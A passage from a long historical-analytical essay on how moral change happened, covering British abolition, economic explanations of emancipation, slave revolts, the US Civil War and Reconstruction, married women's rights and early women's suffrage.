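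Tam thinks the campaign changed what Britons were proud of. She draws on Appiah's view that shame, more than any new argument, ended the slave trade and footbinding. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he applies the same account to duelling. He defines honour as a right to respect under a group's shared code. On his account, people can lose that right through what their group does as well as through their own acts. Chinese reformers learned that foreigners despised their country for footbinding. British workers, Appiah adds, resented slavery because it made the manual labour they lived by look degrading.

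A reviewer of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books doubts that duelling, footbinding and slavery are so alike. Ridicule helped to end footbinding, but the reviewer finds it hard to imagine ridicule ending slavery. The reviewer also suggests that the old arguments against duelling gained force because social classes and public opinion had changed, in which case a new idea of honour may have been more a symptom than a cause.

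Tam is right about who signed, but the signers were responding partly to what enslaved people had said and done. They had read Equiano, and many abolitionist arguments came from interviews with former slaves. In 1792 the clergyman Thomas Gisborne advised petitioners to cite the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, as a further reason to end the trade. Tam accepts that slave resistance and the British campaign worked in tandem. Anderson can still make a weaker claim, that the testimony of the oppressed can correct a society's judgement even when other people present it.

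Honour is a worse guide than testimony. Tam herself says that a nation can take pride in its prosperity or in its humanity, and the slave trade had served pride in prosperity well. The wish to be respected also kept men duelling and parents binding their daughters' feet for centuries.

### Refusing to debate

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, told an audience in Rochester, New York, in July 1852 that he would not argue that slavery was wrong. He said that everyone already knew slavery was wrong for himself, and that arguing the point would insult his listeners.

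Yaure (2018) argues in *Deliberation and Emancipation* that this was more than rhetoric. In his reading, Douglass and his fellow abolitionist Martin Delany thought that reasonable debate could help the slaveholders. Debating whether Black people had rights treated the question as open, and slaveholders had the power to determine the answer. The debate also put Black speakers in an impossible position, because their opponents could say that letting them speak as equals assumed the standing that was in dispute. Douglass responded by asserting his standing without arguing for it. Delany doubted that this would work, since white listeners would hear the assertion as one more claim to dispute.

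Yaure presents this as one of several strategies that Douglass tried, and he allows that refuting a prejudice with evidence may sometimes weaken it. The criticism supports Anderson's view that talk among the powerful corrects little. But it also challenges her account, because she treats escapes and petitions as evidence about whether slavery was acceptable, and Douglass denied that anyone needed more evidence. The criticism would apply at least as strongly to a convened deliberation, because whoever writes the mandate decides which questions are open, and putting someone's moral standing on the agenda already demotes that person.

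### Those who cannot protest

Moral correction does not always require the oppressed to resist. Animals and small children could not organise, but they gained some protection because other people sympathised with them. In 1822 Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle and horses cruelly, and two years later Wilberforce helped found the society that prosecuted offenders. Nineteenth-century reformers restricted child labour, and later made it possible to take children away from violent parents.

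So participation by the oppressed is not strictly necessary, but it may affect how much protection they get. The act of 1822 punished people for beating cattle but still let them kill cattle for food, and two centuries later people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Children have gained more, but they can count on sympathy from legislators, who were all once children and mostly have children of their own. Beings who can neither protest nor count on that kind of sympathy have usually gained protection only where it required little sacrifice from other people. These beings might come to include digital minds (computer systems that may have experiences or interests that count morally).

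### The same methods in other hands

Slave traders and planters also petitioned, and UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes that both sides sent petitions to both Houses. Opponents of women's suffrage collected signatures as well. In New Zealand, the politician Henry Fish paid canvassers to gather them and lost credibility when some turned out to be false. In 1909, a league led by British women presented around 250,000 signatures against women's suffrage. In California in 2008, the winning campaign against same-sex marriage ran advertisements warning that schools would teach young children about it. That message was chosen as carefully as supporters' messages about love and commitment.

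Some people joined mass campaigns both to extend rights and to withhold them. John Hatchard, a Plymouth vicar, signed a call for a meeting against slavery in 1826 and another for a meeting to keep Catholics out of Parliament. Petitions against admitting Catholics far outnumbered those in favour, but Parliament admitted them in 1829.

Anderson could answer that most of these people were defending a privilege, so their protests corrected no bias. But that would not apply to the white labourers of California, many of them poor immigrants, who in the late 1870s held mass meetings against employers and demanded the expulsion of Chinese workers. They had real grievances and little power. In 1882 Congress gave them much of what they wanted by barring Chinese labourers from entering the country. The Chinese labourers harmed by the law had even less power than the protesters, and almost none of them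 could vote.

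## Economic interests and what the changes cost

The white labourers of California campaigned partly for higher wages. Economic interest may also have motivated reforms that look more principled. If people gave up slavery, or legal power over their wives, only once it was no longer profitable, then moral change mostly followed economic incentives and could reverse if those incentives did.

### Had slavery stopped paying?

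The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery after its economy outgrew it. In his account, profits from slave ships and plantations helped pay for British industry, but the sugar colonies declined after American independence. They had lost cheap supplies from North America, their soil was wearing out, and foreign rivals grew sugar for less. Only a protected home market kept them going, and that protection raised the price of sugar in Britain. Manufacturers who wanted free trade came to see the planters as a burden, which gave the abolitionists a chance to succeed.

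Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had wrecked a thriving business. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, draws on his figures. From 1791 to 1805 British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, just when Parliament acted. The decline came afterwards, as sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter over the next 35 years while competing slave economies more than tripled theirs.

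The New York Review of Books pointed out that neither Drescher nor his supporters had explained why so many people at the time believed the West Indies were in decline. MPs who believed this may have thought they were giving up very little. But Kaufmann and Pape note that opponents of abolition constantly publicised its costs, and that observers with no stake usually made gloomy estimates too.

Williams's argument works better for 1833 than for 1807. The planters had between 35 and 56 committed supporters in the Commons in the mid-1820s but fewer than 20 in 1833. Electoral reform had cost them seats. Their colonies had also lost ground to rivals who could still import slaves, so the 1807 ban had itself helped weaken the opponents of emancipation.

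Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about falling profits, but that Williams's link between abolition and free-market ideas proved more durable. Abolition and free trade could conflict, however. After emancipation, import duties protected the British colonies' sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar, which cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Free traders got Parliament to equalise the duties in 1846. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba then grew quickly, and by the late 1840s slave ships were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

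### Where the profits went

Historians still argue over Williams's other claim, that slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution. Sceptics reply that profits from the slave trade were only about 0.5% of national income. But the economist Barbara Solow put profits from slaveholding at around 5%, equal to most of Britain's domestic investment.

Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, tested whether slavery wealth contributed to industrialization by comparing places within Britain. Some places might have invested in slavery because they were already rich, so the study used the weather, which affected slavery wealth by chance. Bad winds lengthened voyages from Africa, so more captives died, and traders who lost money this way were more likely to leave the business. The places these traders' families came from had less slavery wealth by 1833.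 They also had fewer cotton mills and a larger share of workers in farming.

Heblich and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimate that, by 1833, slavery wealth had raised Britain's national income by 3.5%, or about a decade's growth at the time, and income in the places most involved by more than 40%. This contribution was substantial, but far too small to make slavery the main cause of industrialisation.

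Emancipation left these gains intact. The government paid slaveholders for their slaves, and eight of the fifteen founders of a large Bristol cotton works appear in the compensation records.

### What Britain gave up

Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. It stationed warships off Africa, pressed other governments for treaties, and in 1850 sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimated Britain's average yearly losses from 1808 to 1867 in eight categories.

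| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade and its supplies | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for consumers | 0.24% |

They give the total as 1.78%, though the rows add up to 1.95%. They also estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease, including soldiers and officials in West Africa. The National Archives' *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* counts only naval deaths, at more than 1,500.

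Most of the estimated cost is trade that Britain lost. This part of the estimate is the least certain, because merchants who left the slave trade could use their ships and money for something else, and whatever they earned should be subtracted from the loss. The government's own spending on suppression and compensation averaged 0.14% of national income, while rich countries gave an average of 0.23% in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. As a share of national income, Britain's effort cost nearly eight times as much as this aid if all the lost trade is counted, but less than the aid if none of it is.

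In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade, although they expected its abolition to reduce their exports to Africa. Parliament later voted on whether to withdraw the African patrols, and the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan find that principle explains the votes to keep them better than self-interest does. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution whose writer normally looks for self-interest behind politics, summarises their work and agrees with them.

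In Kaufmann and Pape's view, most committed abolitionists were Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of the same corruption that oppressed them at home and feared that God would punish the whole country for it. They do not think generosity towards Africans explains the effort. The abolitionists were never a majority, and they succeeded when politicians who did not share their zeal needed their votes or their good name. The conservatives who dominated Parliament in 1807 found banning the slave trade easier to accept than admitting Catholics or widening the franchise. The ban was expensive for the country, but it cost these conservatives little because the losses would fall mainly overseas.

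### Paying the owners

In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slaveholders, about 40% of the government's annual spending and about 5% of GDP. The government borrowed the money and did not finish repaying the debt until 2015. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could rightfully own a person. But most MPs came from the propertied classes and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

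A Quaker committee had worked out what one family owed a man named Caesar for his years as a slave, but Parliament paid freed people nothing. It also made most of them bear part of the cost of emancipation by requiring them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", until another round of petitions ended the arrangement in 1838.

Marginal Revolution defends compensation as the only practical and peaceful way to free more than 800,000 people. This is a reasonable defence of Parliament's choice in 1833, though it takes for granted that slaveholders had the power to block any alternative. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill's account of abolition credits moral change and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. The omission matters because growing moral opposition to slavery does not by itself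 explain why its beneficiaries gave it up.

Buying out the owners would have been far harder in the United States. In 1860 the market value of enslaved Americans was at least $3 billion, well over half of the country's annual output. In 1862 Congress paid owners in the District of Columbia up to $300 for each person freed. But when Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, most of their congressmen turned it down.

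### Did markets teach people to care?

The historian David Brion Davis suggested that British abolitionists served employers without meaning to, because condemning slavery made wage labour look free by comparison. In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), the historian Thomas Haskell proposed instead that markets had changed which harms people felt responsible for, whatever their interests.

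He began with the fact that nearly everyone lets strangers die. You could sell your car, fly to a country where people are starving and save someone's life. Hardly anyone does this, and hardly anyone thinks that staying at home makes them a killer. Haskell argued that people feel responsible for a distant harm only under four conditions:

1. They believe that they ought to help strangers.
2. They see themselves as causally involved in the harm.
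3. They know a way to stop it.
4. That way is so ordinary that failing to use it would seem strange.

Moral principles supply only the first condition. Haskell thought trade helped supply the others. People who made contracts had to keep promises over long periods and think about the remote effects of their actions, and those who were bad at this lost money. As these habits spread, people began to see distant suffering as something they could prevent.

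The sugar boycott is a good example. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or murder by giving it up for 21 months. Fox thus showed readers how they were involved and gave them something easy to do. Haskell's theory would also help explain the gap Brown describes between disapproving of slavery and acting against it.

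Davis objected that the Dutch had long been among the most commercial people in Europe, yet never had a large antislavery movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Haskell answered that markets made such a movement possible but did not guarantee one. That answer makes his theory consistent with the Dutch case, but the theory then cannot explain why the movement arose in Britain in the 1780s. Slave traders also had the habits he describes, since they bought on credit, insured their voyages and planned a year or more ahead. Critics also asked why people came to feel more responsible for slaves overseas than for factory workers nearby.

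Even if Haskell is right, someone who feels responsible for distant people may not treat them well. Many abolitionists wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers, which Kaufmann and Pape call cultural imperialism.

### Why men gave rights to wives

In the early nineteenth century a married woman in England or the United States could not own property, make contracts, keep her earnings or claim custody of her children. By the end of the century she could do most of these things. All the legislators who changed the law, and nearly all the voters who elected them, were men. *Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt, 2009) asks what men stood to gain.

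In their model, each spouse's welfare is

log(own consumption) + σ × log(spouse's consumption) + δ × log(number of children) + γ × (average welfare of sons and daughters).

The number σ is between 0 and 1, so people care about their spouse's consumption but less than about their own. People also put a weight δ on having children. The weight on the children's welfare, γ, is larger for women than for men, an assumption based on studies in which mothers who control money spend more of it on their children. If husbands decide everything, they consume more than their wives. If husband and wife decide together, they consume equal amounts, have fewer children and educate them more.

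Each man would like other men's wives to have rights, but not his own wife. He cares about his daughters and does not want their husbands to have complete power over them. He also wants his children to marry educated people, and other couples will educate their children more if the mothers have a say. Sharing power with his own wife would not achieve either aim, because it would change only his own household. A law would change other households, but it would also require him to share power with his wife.

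A husband's loss from a law expanding wives' rights stays the same whatever education is worth. In Doepke and Tertilt's numerical example, a husband in sole charge takes about 60% of the couple's consumption, and sharing power cuts this to 50%. His gain from the law grows as education becomes more valuable, and once the return to education passes a threshold, he votes for the law. All the men in the model are identical, so they all switch at once. If men differed, those with most to gain would switch first, and the law would pass once the typical voter switched.

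The result depends on how much fathers are assumed to care about their children compared with mothers. If they cared equally, giving wives more power would not increase schooling, and the return to education would not affect the vote. If fathers cared less than a third as much as mothers, they might never switch in the model.

The timing roughly fits the model. The share of English children aged 5 to 14 in school rose from under 10% in 1850 to about 70% by 1900, and Parliament passed the main property reforms in 1870 and 1882. In both countries, the public debate moved from husbands' rights towards children's needs. But there is little direct evidence on the return to education, which drives the model. American clerks earned 1.93 times as much as labourers in the 1830s and 2.5 times as much in 1895, but the economic historians who reported these figures were unsure how much the ratio had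 changed over the century, and concluded only that it had not fallen and had not risen by much.

The model covers married women's property, custody and divorce. It can also explain why many places let women vote for school boards before letting them vote in any other election, since men who underinvest in schools might want mothers' votes to correct this. It does not explain why women gained the general franchise, which later accounts explain by the calculations of political parties. It also does not explain equal treatment at work. Many American employers refused to hire married women as teachers or clerks until the Second World War. In the model, higher demand for women's labour gives men no extra reason to share power.

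Fernandez (2010) also sets men's interests as husbands against their interests as fathers, but she gives more weight to falling fertility, which she argues hastened reform. She tested her model against the dates when American states gave married women rights over property and earnings. Marginal Revolution's *Women’s liberation as a financial innovation* (2019) quotes a study by Moshe Hazan, David Weiss and Hosny Zoabi, who found that these laws increased the supply of credit and moved workers out of farming. Such benefits may have helped the laws last, but they are not evidence that legislators foresaw them.

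If Doepke and Tertilt are right, women gained these rights partly because the rights were useful to men. In a version of the model where each generation votes anew, men would take the rights away if education lost enough of its value. Women in England and the United States can now vote against that, but the possibility matters for a future where human skills earn little.

### When the majority pays almost nothing

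Same-sex marriage cost most people no money, and no group stood to lose its fortune, as the planters had. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on spending, estimated that legalising it nationwide would improve the federal budget by slightly less than $1 billion a year. In 2015, 379 employers and business organisations told the Supreme Court that having different marriage laws in different states was a nuisance. Opponents did feel that they were losing something, since many thought the change would damage marriage or force them to act against their religion.

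The low cost of same-sex marriage probably helps explain why support could grow so quickly once it began. It does not explain why support began to grow when it did, because same-sex marriage would also have cost little in 1970, when hardly anyone supported it.

Marriage law once gave husbands and wives different powers, which was one obstacle to same-sex marriage because a marriage between two women would have had nobody to exercise the husband's powers. Over more than a century, legislators and judges removed nearly all these differences for reasons unrelated to gay couples. By 2000 the existing rules could apply to same-sex couples almost unchanged.

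### Interests can favour either side

Low cost helped all three causes. It helped Denmark ban its slave trade before Britain did, through a decree issued in 1792 that took effect in 1803. The finance minister behind the decree was the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. But the trade mattered little to the Danish economy, its African forts were expensive, and the government expected Britain and France to ban their own trades soon and then press Denmark to follow.

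Economic change can just as easily raise the cost of doing right. British cotton mills needed raw cotton, and after Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794, American planters could clean it cheaply enough to supply them. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. This growth counts against the view that industrialisation was bound to end slavery.

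Moral opinion in the South changed with the region's economic interests. Many leading Southerners of the 1780s called slavery an evil they did not know how to end. In 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good".

Economic change, then, lowers the cost of some reforms and raises the cost of others, so it does not reliably favour better values. A lower cost also helps only if somebody already wants the reform. Men's growing interest in education comes closest to an exception, because it gave them a positive reason to support women's rights. But it would have given them the same reason to support any other rule that got more children educated, just or unjust.

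## Slave revolts and war

Slaveholders in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and in the cotton states of the American South had far more to lose than the Quakers of Philadelphia. Ending slavery took a war in both places. Britain ended slavery by an act of Parliament, but the act came less than two years after the largest slave revolt in the history of its Caribbean colonies.

### Saint-Domingue, 1791 to 1804

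In 1789 Saint-Domingue supplied about 40% of Europe's sugar. Nearly 500,000 enslaved people lived there, with some 30,000 white colonists and about as many free people of colour. In August 1791 the enslaved workers of the northern plain revolted, burning cane fields and killing planters, and within weeks they held much of the region.

France could not defeat the rebels in Saint-Domingue, and from early 1793 it was also at war with Britain and Spain. Spain, which held the eastern part of the island, recruited the rebels as soldiers, and many planters invited in the British. The French commissioner, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, was short of troops and offered freedom to enslaved men who would fight for the Republic. In August 1793 he declared everyone in the north free. Delegates took the news to Paris, and on 4 February 1794 the National Convention abolished slavery in every French colony.

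French abolitionists had founded a society in 1788, but it had asked for gradual measures and won little. The Convention largely ratified what the revolt and the war had already brought about. Its abolition law took effect only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and Cayenne. Martinique's planters put themselves under British protection, and colonists on two French islands in the Indian Ocean refused to obey it.

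Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had been fighting for Spain, joined the French in 1794 and by 1801 ruled the whole island. He upheld emancipation but used soldiers to keep freed people working on the plantations for a share of the crop.

In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to take back control of Saint-Domingue. A law of 20 May kept slavery in Martinique and other colonies that Britain was returning. In July Napoleon restored it in Guadeloupe, where his troops had just crushed an uprising. When the news reached Saint-Domingue, Black officers who had gone over to the French changed sides again. Yellow fever was already destroying the French army. Louverture died in a French prison, but Jean-Jacques Dessalines won the war and declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804. By rough estimates, 200,000 Black Haitians and more than 50,000 French troops had died since 1791. In the months after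 independence, Dessalines had most of the remaining French colonists killed.

People in Guadeloupe had as good a claim to freedom as people in Saint-Domingue, and the same law had freed them. But they lost the fighting, and slavery returned to Guadeloupe until 1848. Haiti's victory did not weaken slavery in the rest of the Caribbean, at least at first. Cuban planters took over much of Haiti's share of the sugar market and bought more slaves to do it.

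### Demerara and Jamaica

In 1823 the British government told its colonies to treat slaves better, as a first step towards freeing them at an unstated date. In Demerara, on the coast of South America, enslaved people heard that Parliament had already freed them and that the colony's rulers were hiding the order. Around 10,000 of them rose that August. They mostly locked white people up rather than killing them. Troops killed at least 200 rebels, and the authorities executed 27 more.

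A court martial also sentenced John Smith, an English missionary, to death, and he died in prison. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, later said in a parliamentary speech printed in Hansard's *Slavery in the Colonies* that the prosecution had relied on a line in Smith's private journal. In it, Smith wrote that the evils of slavery could not be mitigated and the system had to be abolished. Just before quoting that line, Buxton had read out a protest of October 1831 in which a committee of planters said much the same.

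The Jamaican revolt began as a strike. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Mishandled Emancipation* (2015), slaves led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe refused to go back to work after Christmas 1831 unless they were promised wages. On 27 December rebels set fire to an estate in St James parish, and the revolt spread across the west of the island. Estimates of the number who took part range from 20,000 to 60,000. The rebels burned more than 200 plantations, and 14 white people died. Estimates of how many enslaved people died range from about 300 to 900, the figure given in Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion*. The authorities hanged Sharpe on 23 May 1832. The next day, Buxton asked the Commons to appoint a committee on how to end slavery.

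### Why Parliament acted in 1833

Gott (2020), in *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery*, argues that the revolts forced a reluctant government to act. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the Jamaican revolt the "immediate cause" of the vote. Buxton warned MPs that if they did not free the slaves, the slaves would take their freedom in a "servile war". He said Britain would have to fight this war in a deadly climate while its own public sided with the slaves.

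Buxton had a strong motive to exaggerate the danger, but Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the government's plan in May 1833, also thought delay was dangerous. In the speech printed in Hansard's *Ministerial Proposition*, he said nobody could keep news of the debates from reaching the slaves, and told the House "you cannot recede—you cannot stand still".

In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, the historian João Pedro Marques calls it an "overinterpretation" to credit abolition to revolts. Enslaved people had been rebelling in the Caribbean for three centuries, and governments had normally responded with troops and executions. The Jamaican rebels were also defeated. Fear of another revolt could have led Parliament to send more soldiers, so something else must explain why it abolished slavery soon after the rebels' defeat.

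Stanley himself credited public opinion, saying that the country's determination to end slavery came from sincere religious feeling and that no minister could ignore it. The petitions of 1833 support his explanation, but campaigners had also sent more than 5,000 petitions in 1830 and 1831 without getting an act.

The Reform Act of 1832 passed between the two petition drives. It abolished 56 small boroughs, which had returned 111 MPs according to The Victorian Web, and gave seats to large towns such as Manchester and Birmingham. University of Warwick figures put the number of voters in England and Wales at 390,700 in 1832, up from 74,638 the year before, though part of the rise came from more seats being contested. Abolitionists published lists of acceptable and unacceptable candidates, and more than a hundred of the winners had pledged to support immediate emancipation. Still, the old House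 of Commons had agreed in May 1832, before the election, to a committee on ending slavery.

By 1833 the government had also exhausted its milder options. Stanley told the House that every colony with its own assembly had rejected the reforms proposed in 1824. In 1826 the government sent those assemblies eight draft bills, and they adopted none.

These causes also reinforced one another. In 1830 and 1831 British campaigners switched from asking for gradual change to demanding immediate emancipation. According to the Economic History Society's summary of Ward's article, some historians think news of this demand helped set off the Jamaican revolt, because it gave enslaved people the impression that they were already free. White colonists blamed the missionaries and destroyed fourteen chapels, which angered churchgoers in Britain. Haigh (2020) quotes the memoir of a missionary who considered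 this anger decisive, though missionaries had an obvious interest in telling the story that way.

The revolt probably explains the timing better than anything else. But without the campaign, MPs would have had little reason to respond with emancipation, and the planters' allies might have blocked it in the old Parliament. The planters still had enough influence to improve their terms. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, Buxton complained that every important change to the bill had favoured them.

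### Why argument failed in the American South

In January 1832, as troops were putting down the revolt in Jamaica, Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation. The previous August, Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, had led a revolt in Virginia that killed about 55 white people. The legislators were at least as frightened as MPs in London, but they rejected emancipation and tightened the laws against Black preachers and gatherings. Many legislators owned slaves, and emancipation would have directly affected their voters.

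William Lloyd Garrison founded *The Liberator*, a Boston newspaper that demanded immediate abolition, in 1831. In 1835 a national antislavery society, formed two years earlier, mailed pamphlets to the South, and a mob in Charleston seized them from the post office and burned them. The postmaster general then let Southern postmasters refuse to deliver them. Southern states made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them. White Southerners who turned against slavery, such as the sisters Sarah and Angelina Grimké of South Carolina, tended to move north. As a result, few white people in the South heard the case against slavery from someone they trusted.

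Abolitionists won more support in the North, but they remained a minority there. Many more Northerners objected to slavery spreading west, where they wanted land for free farmers. The Republican Party, founded in 1854, promised to keep slavery out of the western territories and leave it alone in the states that had it. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in Dred Scott that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories, which made the dispute worse.

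Abraham Lincoln won the presidency for the Republicans in 1860 with about 40% of the vote and almost none of it from the South. Seven slave states left the Union before he took office, to protect slavery. Mississippi's convention explained that its position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". Lincoln had no plan to abolish slavery. He had promised not to touch it in the states, and was even willing to accept a constitutional amendment guaranteeing it. In April 1861 Confederate forces started the war by firing on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour. Lincoln called for troops, and four more states seceded.

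### From a war for the Union to a war against slavery

In July 1861 Congress resolved that the war's purpose was to preserve the Union and not to interfere with slavery. Enslaved people were already making this policy hard to keep. In May, three men whom the Confederates had put to work on an artillery position escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union fort in Virginia. When their owner's agent asked for them back, the commander, Benjamin Butler, refused because returning them would have helped the enemy, and declared them "contraband of war". Hundreds more people arrived within weeks. By the end of the war perhaps 500,000 had reached Union lines.

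Each arrival forced an officer to decide whether to send a useful worker back to the enemy. In August 1861 Congress let the army keep slaves whom the Confederates had used for military work. In March 1862 it forbade officers to return any fugitives, and in July it declared that slaves who escaped from rebel owners were free. The war was going badly, and the Union needed men. Lincoln told his cabinet in July that he meant to free the slaves of the Confederacy, but he waited for a military success before announcing it in September.

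The Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 declared that all slaves in areas still in rebellion were free, and it allowed Black men to join the army. About 180,000 served, most of them former slaves. Lincoln issued the proclamation as a war measure, so the courts might have overturned it in peacetime. It did not apply to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, or to Tennessee and some other areas that the Union army already held.

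A constitutional amendment would remove both problems. The Senate passed one in April 1864, but it fell short of two-thirds in the House that June. After Lincoln's re-election, the House passed it on 31 January 1865 by 119 votes to 56, two more than it needed. The Thirteenth Amendment took effect in December, when 27 of the 36 states had ratified it. Eight of the 27 were former Confederate states, whose new governments President Andrew Johnson was pressing to ratify. The amendment would have failed without them, so even ratification depended on the army's victory.

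The American Civil War killed about 698,000 people, according to *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024). The traditional figure was 618,000, and a 2011 estimate from a 1% sample of the census was about 750,000. The 2024 study used the full census to compare the death rates of men and women of military age, and counted male deaths beyond the normal gap as war deaths. The total ranges from 647,000 to 749,000, depending on which peacetime decade sets that gap. In the core Confederate states, 13% of native-born white males of military age died, compared with 5% in the core Northern states. The total includes 36,000 Black soldiers but leaves out Black civilians, many of whom died of disease in crowded camps behind Union lines.

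### What victory did not settle

In 1865 and 1866 Southern legislatures passed codes that tied freed people to plantation work. Congress responded in 1867 by putting most of the South under military rule and requiring its states to let Black men vote. This began the main phase of Reconstruction, the attempt to rebuild the South on new terms. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, banned denying anyone the vote because of race.

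In *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (1963), a federal district court reviewed the state's history to establish why it had adopted its voting rules. Black men held half the seats in the convention that wrote the state's 1868 constitution, which gave them the vote and desegregated the schools. White opponents organised armed groups, which killed at least 59 Black people at Colfax in 1873 and briefly overthrew the state government in 1874, until President Grant sent troops. In 1877 his successor withdrew federal troops as part of a bargain over the disputed presidential election.

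| Year | Black voters registered | White voters registered |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 84,527 | 45,189 |
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Black men thus stayed on the rolls for twenty years after the troops left, although fraud and intimidation often made their votes ineffective. The court suggested that white leaders may at first have feared that the federal government would intervene again. In the 1890s white voters split between parties, and Black votes decided the result in many parishes (Louisiana's counties). The ruling Democrats then set out to remove Black voters from the rolls.

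The court's comparison of 1897 with 1900 doesn't separate the effect of the state's new constitution of 1898 from that of registration laws passed in the two years before it. According to the 1898 figures in 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*, those laws had already removed nine-tenths of Black voters. They also removed more than half of white voters. The constitution then let many white men back in through a "grandfather clause", which exempted men from the literacy and property tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867. Black men in Louisiana gained the vote only after that date.

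Black citizens sued and lost. By 1910 only 730 Black voters remained on Louisiana's rolls, and the Supreme Court did not strike down grandfather clauses until 1915. Louisiana later made applicants interpret a passage of the constitution to the registrar's satisfaction. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that this test cut Black registration by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used it and hardly affected white registration. Black Southerners regained the vote on a large scale only after 1965, when Congress again sent federal officials to register them.

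The war ended legal slavery, and no Southern state restored it, but the war had not persuaded most white Southerners that Black people were their equals. Black men's right to vote therefore depended on Northerners willing to enforce it, and after 1877 there were too few of them.

### When the stronger side wins

One objection to relying on force is that the stronger side wins, whether or not it is right. Napoleon's army used force to restore slavery in Guadeloupe, as Dessalines did to end it in Haiti. In 1836 American settlers in Texas won a war of independence from Mexico, which had abolished slavery seven years earlier. Their new constitution protected slavery and barred their congress from freeing anyone's slaves.

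Slavery arguably has a weakness that most other injustices lack, because it depends on what Buxton called "labour extorted by force". Enslaved people can stop work, burn the crop or escape, and in wartime they can join the enemy. Sonthonax in 1793 and Lincoln in 1862 both led governments that had not gone to war to end slavery, but both turned to emancipation partly because they needed soldiers. Slaveholders could not easily offer freedom in return for military service. The Confederate Congress agreed to enlist Black soldiers only in March 1865, weeks before the main Confederate army surrendered, and its law did not promise them freedom.

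War tended to work against slavery, at least where slaveholders had a powerful enemy willing to recruit their slaves. Rebels without such help nearly always lost, which is one reason slavery lasted for thousands of years. Refusing to work also gives people no leverage when nobody needs their labour. In the 1830s, for example, the United States drove tens of thousands of Native Americans out of the Southeast because settlers wanted their land.

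The same limit helps explain what happened in Louisiana. The Democrats there did not need Black workers' votes after 1877, though planters still needed their labor. Those workers could bargain a little over terms or leave, and many eventually left for the North.

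## How men who held the vote came to share it

Women had less leverage than enslaved people had in wartime, because no army needed women to change sides. In most countries that held elections before 1900, only men could vote or sit in the legislature, so women got the vote when enough of those men agreed to share it. By agreeing, each man roughly halved the weight of his own vote. Doepke and Tertilt argue that wives gained property rights because husbands worried about their daughters. That may be right, but those worries do not explain why men shared the vote.

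### What a party stands to gain

In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that most politicians resisted women's suffrage until they needed women's votes. On her theory, a politician supports it when he faces close competition and expects women, on average, to prefer his party. An organised suffrage movement makes that expectation credible. Parties have no past votes by which to judge women who have never voted, but a movement can show a party which women want the vote and what they care about. After the reform, the movement's branches can bring these women to the polls.

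Suppose a party has 48% of the male vote and expects 55% of women's. If equal numbers of men and women vote, its share rises to 51.5% and it wins. Its rival falls from 52% to 48.5%, so it resists. The party can gain even if fewer women than men vote. Let *m* be its share among men, *w* its share among women, and *t* the number of women who vote for each man who does. Its new share is

(*m* + *t* × *w*) / (1 + *t*).

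With these figures, the party's share passes 50% once *t* exceeds 0.4, or 40 women voting for every 100 men. Misjudging women's preferences would hurt the party more than low turnout among women. If only 45% of women support it, its share is 46.5%, and it loses by a wider margin than it would have with only men voting.

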